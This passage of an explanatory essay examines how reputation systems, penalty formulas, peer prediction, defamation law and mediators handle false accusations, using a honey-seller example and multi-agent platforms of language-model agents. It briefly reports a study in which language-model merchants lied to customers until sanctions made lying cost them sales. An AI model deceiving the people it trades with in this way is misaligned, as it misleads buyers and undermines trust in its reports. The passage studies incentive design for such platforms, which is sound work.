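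The system also examines the current answers, so a good record can't fully protect an agent whose new answer looks suspicious. It limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same language model. On a set of maths problems, it got 62% right under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

A platform could apply the same limit to its juries, so that ten jurors running on one model don't count as ten independent opinions. It would need a reliable register of which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system has this information, which seems reasonable on a managed platform but less so where anyone can connect an agent. Their system also judges an answer partly by how well it agrees with the others, so a juror who alone sees that the seller is innocent might lose influence, much as the most honest agent did in the reputation simulation.

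### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

Sometimes no verifier can find out what happened, and a platform has only complaints to go on. The rule by Yang and colleagues, which forgives complaints up to a threshold, is designed for this case. If D is a seller's complaint rate, r its reputation and τ the threshold,

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The platform bases τ on the lowest complaint rates among its sellers, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The factor 1 + λr makes penalties heavier for trusted sellers. In the study's marketplace, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6.

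If competitors file false complaints about every seller, the lowest complaint rates rise, which raises the formula's threshold. Honest sellers stay below it, but the higher threshold also applies to liars. If competitors target only the honey seller, the threshold hardly changes and the seller's complaint rate exceeds it.

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and c is twice the rate at which reputation recovers. The table shows where an honest seller's reputation would settle under this rule and under a flat penalty that counts every complaint.

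| Complaint rate | Reputation, flat penalty | Reputation, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (mistakes only) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 7.5% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 17.5% | 0.65 | 0.47 |

For a seller with 1,000 buyers, the first 25 false complaints would do no damage, but another 50 would leave the seller worse off than under the flat penalty. The threshold protects honest sellers from mistakes and small campaigns but could make a large campaign more effective.

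Yang and colleagues found that their language-model merchants became much more honest when lying reduced their sales, provided the system also reminded them to reconsider their behaviour after their score fell. An honest merchant falsely accused by rivals would get the same reminder and might delete true claims, such as that its honey is organic, to stop the complaints.

#### Peer prediction

Another approach is to pay people for reports in a way that makes honesty profitable, even though nobody can check them. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses the fact that one buyer's experience is evidence about the next buyer's.

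For example, suppose half of all honey sellers are good and 90% of buyers like their honey, while only 20% like the honey of the rest. A buyer who liked a jar should then expect another buyer of the same honey to like it with a probability of 77%. For one who disliked it, the figure is 28%. The site turns each report into the matching prediction p and compares it with the report of one other buyer, setting x to 1 if that buyer liked the honey and 0 otherwise. It then pays

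1 − (x − p)²

If the other buyer is truthful, a buyer who liked the honey can expect 82 cents for saying so and 58 cents for a false complaint. The site can multiply the payments to deter buyers with stronger motives to lie. To deter a competitor who gains $50 from each false complaint, it would have to multiply them by about 204, which would make truthful reports very expensive. It could save money by subtracting a fixed fee from each payment, but some truthful buyers would then have to pay the site.

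The method fails if the competitor also controls the report used for comparison. When two of its accounts both complain, each earns 92 cents, more than a truthful buyer can expect. Reporters could also settle on always complaining, regardless of the honey's quality. A buyer who then truthfully praised the honey would earn only 40 cents, less than for a false complaint.

In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings point out another limit of peer prediction. The method suits services that treat all customers alike, such as a website that runs the same program for everyone. A barber can take care over one customer and rush the next, so one bad shave is weak evidence of what other customers experienced. A honey seller who diluted only some jars would cause the same problem.

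For such cases they propose the scheme described earlier, which penalizes both the client and the provider when their reports conflict. They cite a similar scheme by Papaioannou and Stamoulis for networks in which users exchange services directly. In experiments, that scheme deterred several common ways of lying. Penalizing both sides does not require knowing who told the truth, but it also penalizes an honest party whenever the other one lies.

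### Defamation law

People rely mainly on courts to verify accusations that damage a reputation. Defamation law lets the target sue the accuser. English and American law divide the burden of proof differently.

| Question | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | The accuser must prove that it is substantially true. | The target usually has to prove that it is false. |
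| What did the accuser know? | The target doesn't normally have to prove that the accuser was at fault. | A private target generally has to prove at least carelessness. A public figure has to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. |
| How much harm did it do? | The target must show serious harm, which for a business means serious financial loss. | The requirement depends on the state and the kind of statement. |

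An innocent honey seller would usually prefer the English rule, since the competitor would have to produce evidence that the honey contained syrup. Under the American rule, the seller would have to show that it contained none, so good records would be far more valuable. But the English rule is harder on a truthful buyer who threw the jar away and can't prove what was in it.

The division is less clear if the competitor attacks only the honey and doesn't call the seller dishonest. Both countries have separate claims for false statements about goods, but the seller generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the accuser acted with malice. Vague remarks such as "I wouldn't trust that honey" often count as opinion, which is harder to sue over. American law also generally protects review sites from liability for what their users write, so the seller has to find the author of an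 anonymous review before suing.

A lawsuit can cost more than it recovers. Suppose the seller could win $40,000, has a 90% chance of success, and each side would spend $50,000 on lawyers. In the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers, the seller would lose $14,000 on average. In England, the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. If the loser paid all of them, the seller would gain $26,000 on average, but a small business might reasonably decline to sue because it would have a 10% chance of losing $100,000.

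Courts are also slow. A case can easily last more than a year, and damages cover some of the seller's losses but may not bring back the customers who left in the first week.

### How penalties silence true accusers

People who tell the truth face the same costs. Suppose a buyer finds syrup in a jar and says so publicly, and the dishonest seller sues her for $40,000. Even with a 90% chance of winning, she can expect to lose $54,000 in the United States, including her lawyers' fees, or $14,000 in England. She gains nothing by warning others, so her cheapest choice is to keep quiet, or to delete the review if the seller threatens to sue.

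A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a suit brought to silence critics. Most US states have laws against SLAPPs, and many of these laws let courts dismiss weak cases early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. They protect truthful buyers, but they can also make suing riskier for an honest seller with incomplete evidence.

The payoff condition allows a rough estimate of how many true accusers a penalty can silence and still be worthwhile. Suppose a penalty on accusers reduces q from 5% to 1% in the honey market. If it silenced no true accusers, honesty would become much more profitable relative to lying. If it silenced more than about two in five, d would fall so far that lying would become more attractive than before. Where slander is more common, a penalty can silence more true accusers and still be worthwhile. If it reduced q from 20% to 4%, it could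 silence about two in three.

Agents on a platform would face a similar choice under the rule that removes failed accusers. Suppose the verifier recognizes 80% of true reports, and an agent's place on the platform is worth 100 to it. A truthful agent that reports a liar has an expected loss of 20, so it gains by reporting only if the liar's removal is worth more than 25 to it. A competitor may gain that much, but a bystander probably won't. The rule could therefore leave most reporting to the agents with the strongest motive to lie.

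In the delivery market that Jurca and Faltings study, a client who keeps reporting bad service despite the fine for complaining can earn a reputation for truthful reporting, and the service will then stop cheating her. She is more likely to keep reporting if the fine is small and the service responds quickly. Clients with better alternatives are also safer, since they will leave if the service cheats too often.

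An always-honest buyer who fears a fine can stay silent about bad honey, because not reporting a problem isn't a lie. But unlike other frightened buyers, who might post a good review, she can't add false praise to the record.

A platform can encourage agents to report violations by rewarding reports that the verifier upholds. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing small rewards of this kind and requiring each agent to review another, chosen at random, every few rounds. Compulsory reviews would bring in reports from bystanders, and a review that found nothing wrong would help an honest target. But rewards could encourage agents to search for trivial violations, and compulsory reviews give every slanderer a regular opportunity to make false accusations.

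Preventing fraud may work better than judging complaints afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experimental marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. This worked better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. A mediator in the honey market could hold the buyer's money until a laboratory had tested the jar. New customers could then buy from the seller without deciding whether to believe the competitor, though they would have to trust the mediator. Testing every jar would probably cost more than the honey is worth, so the mediator would have to test random samples from each batch and refund buyers when one failed.
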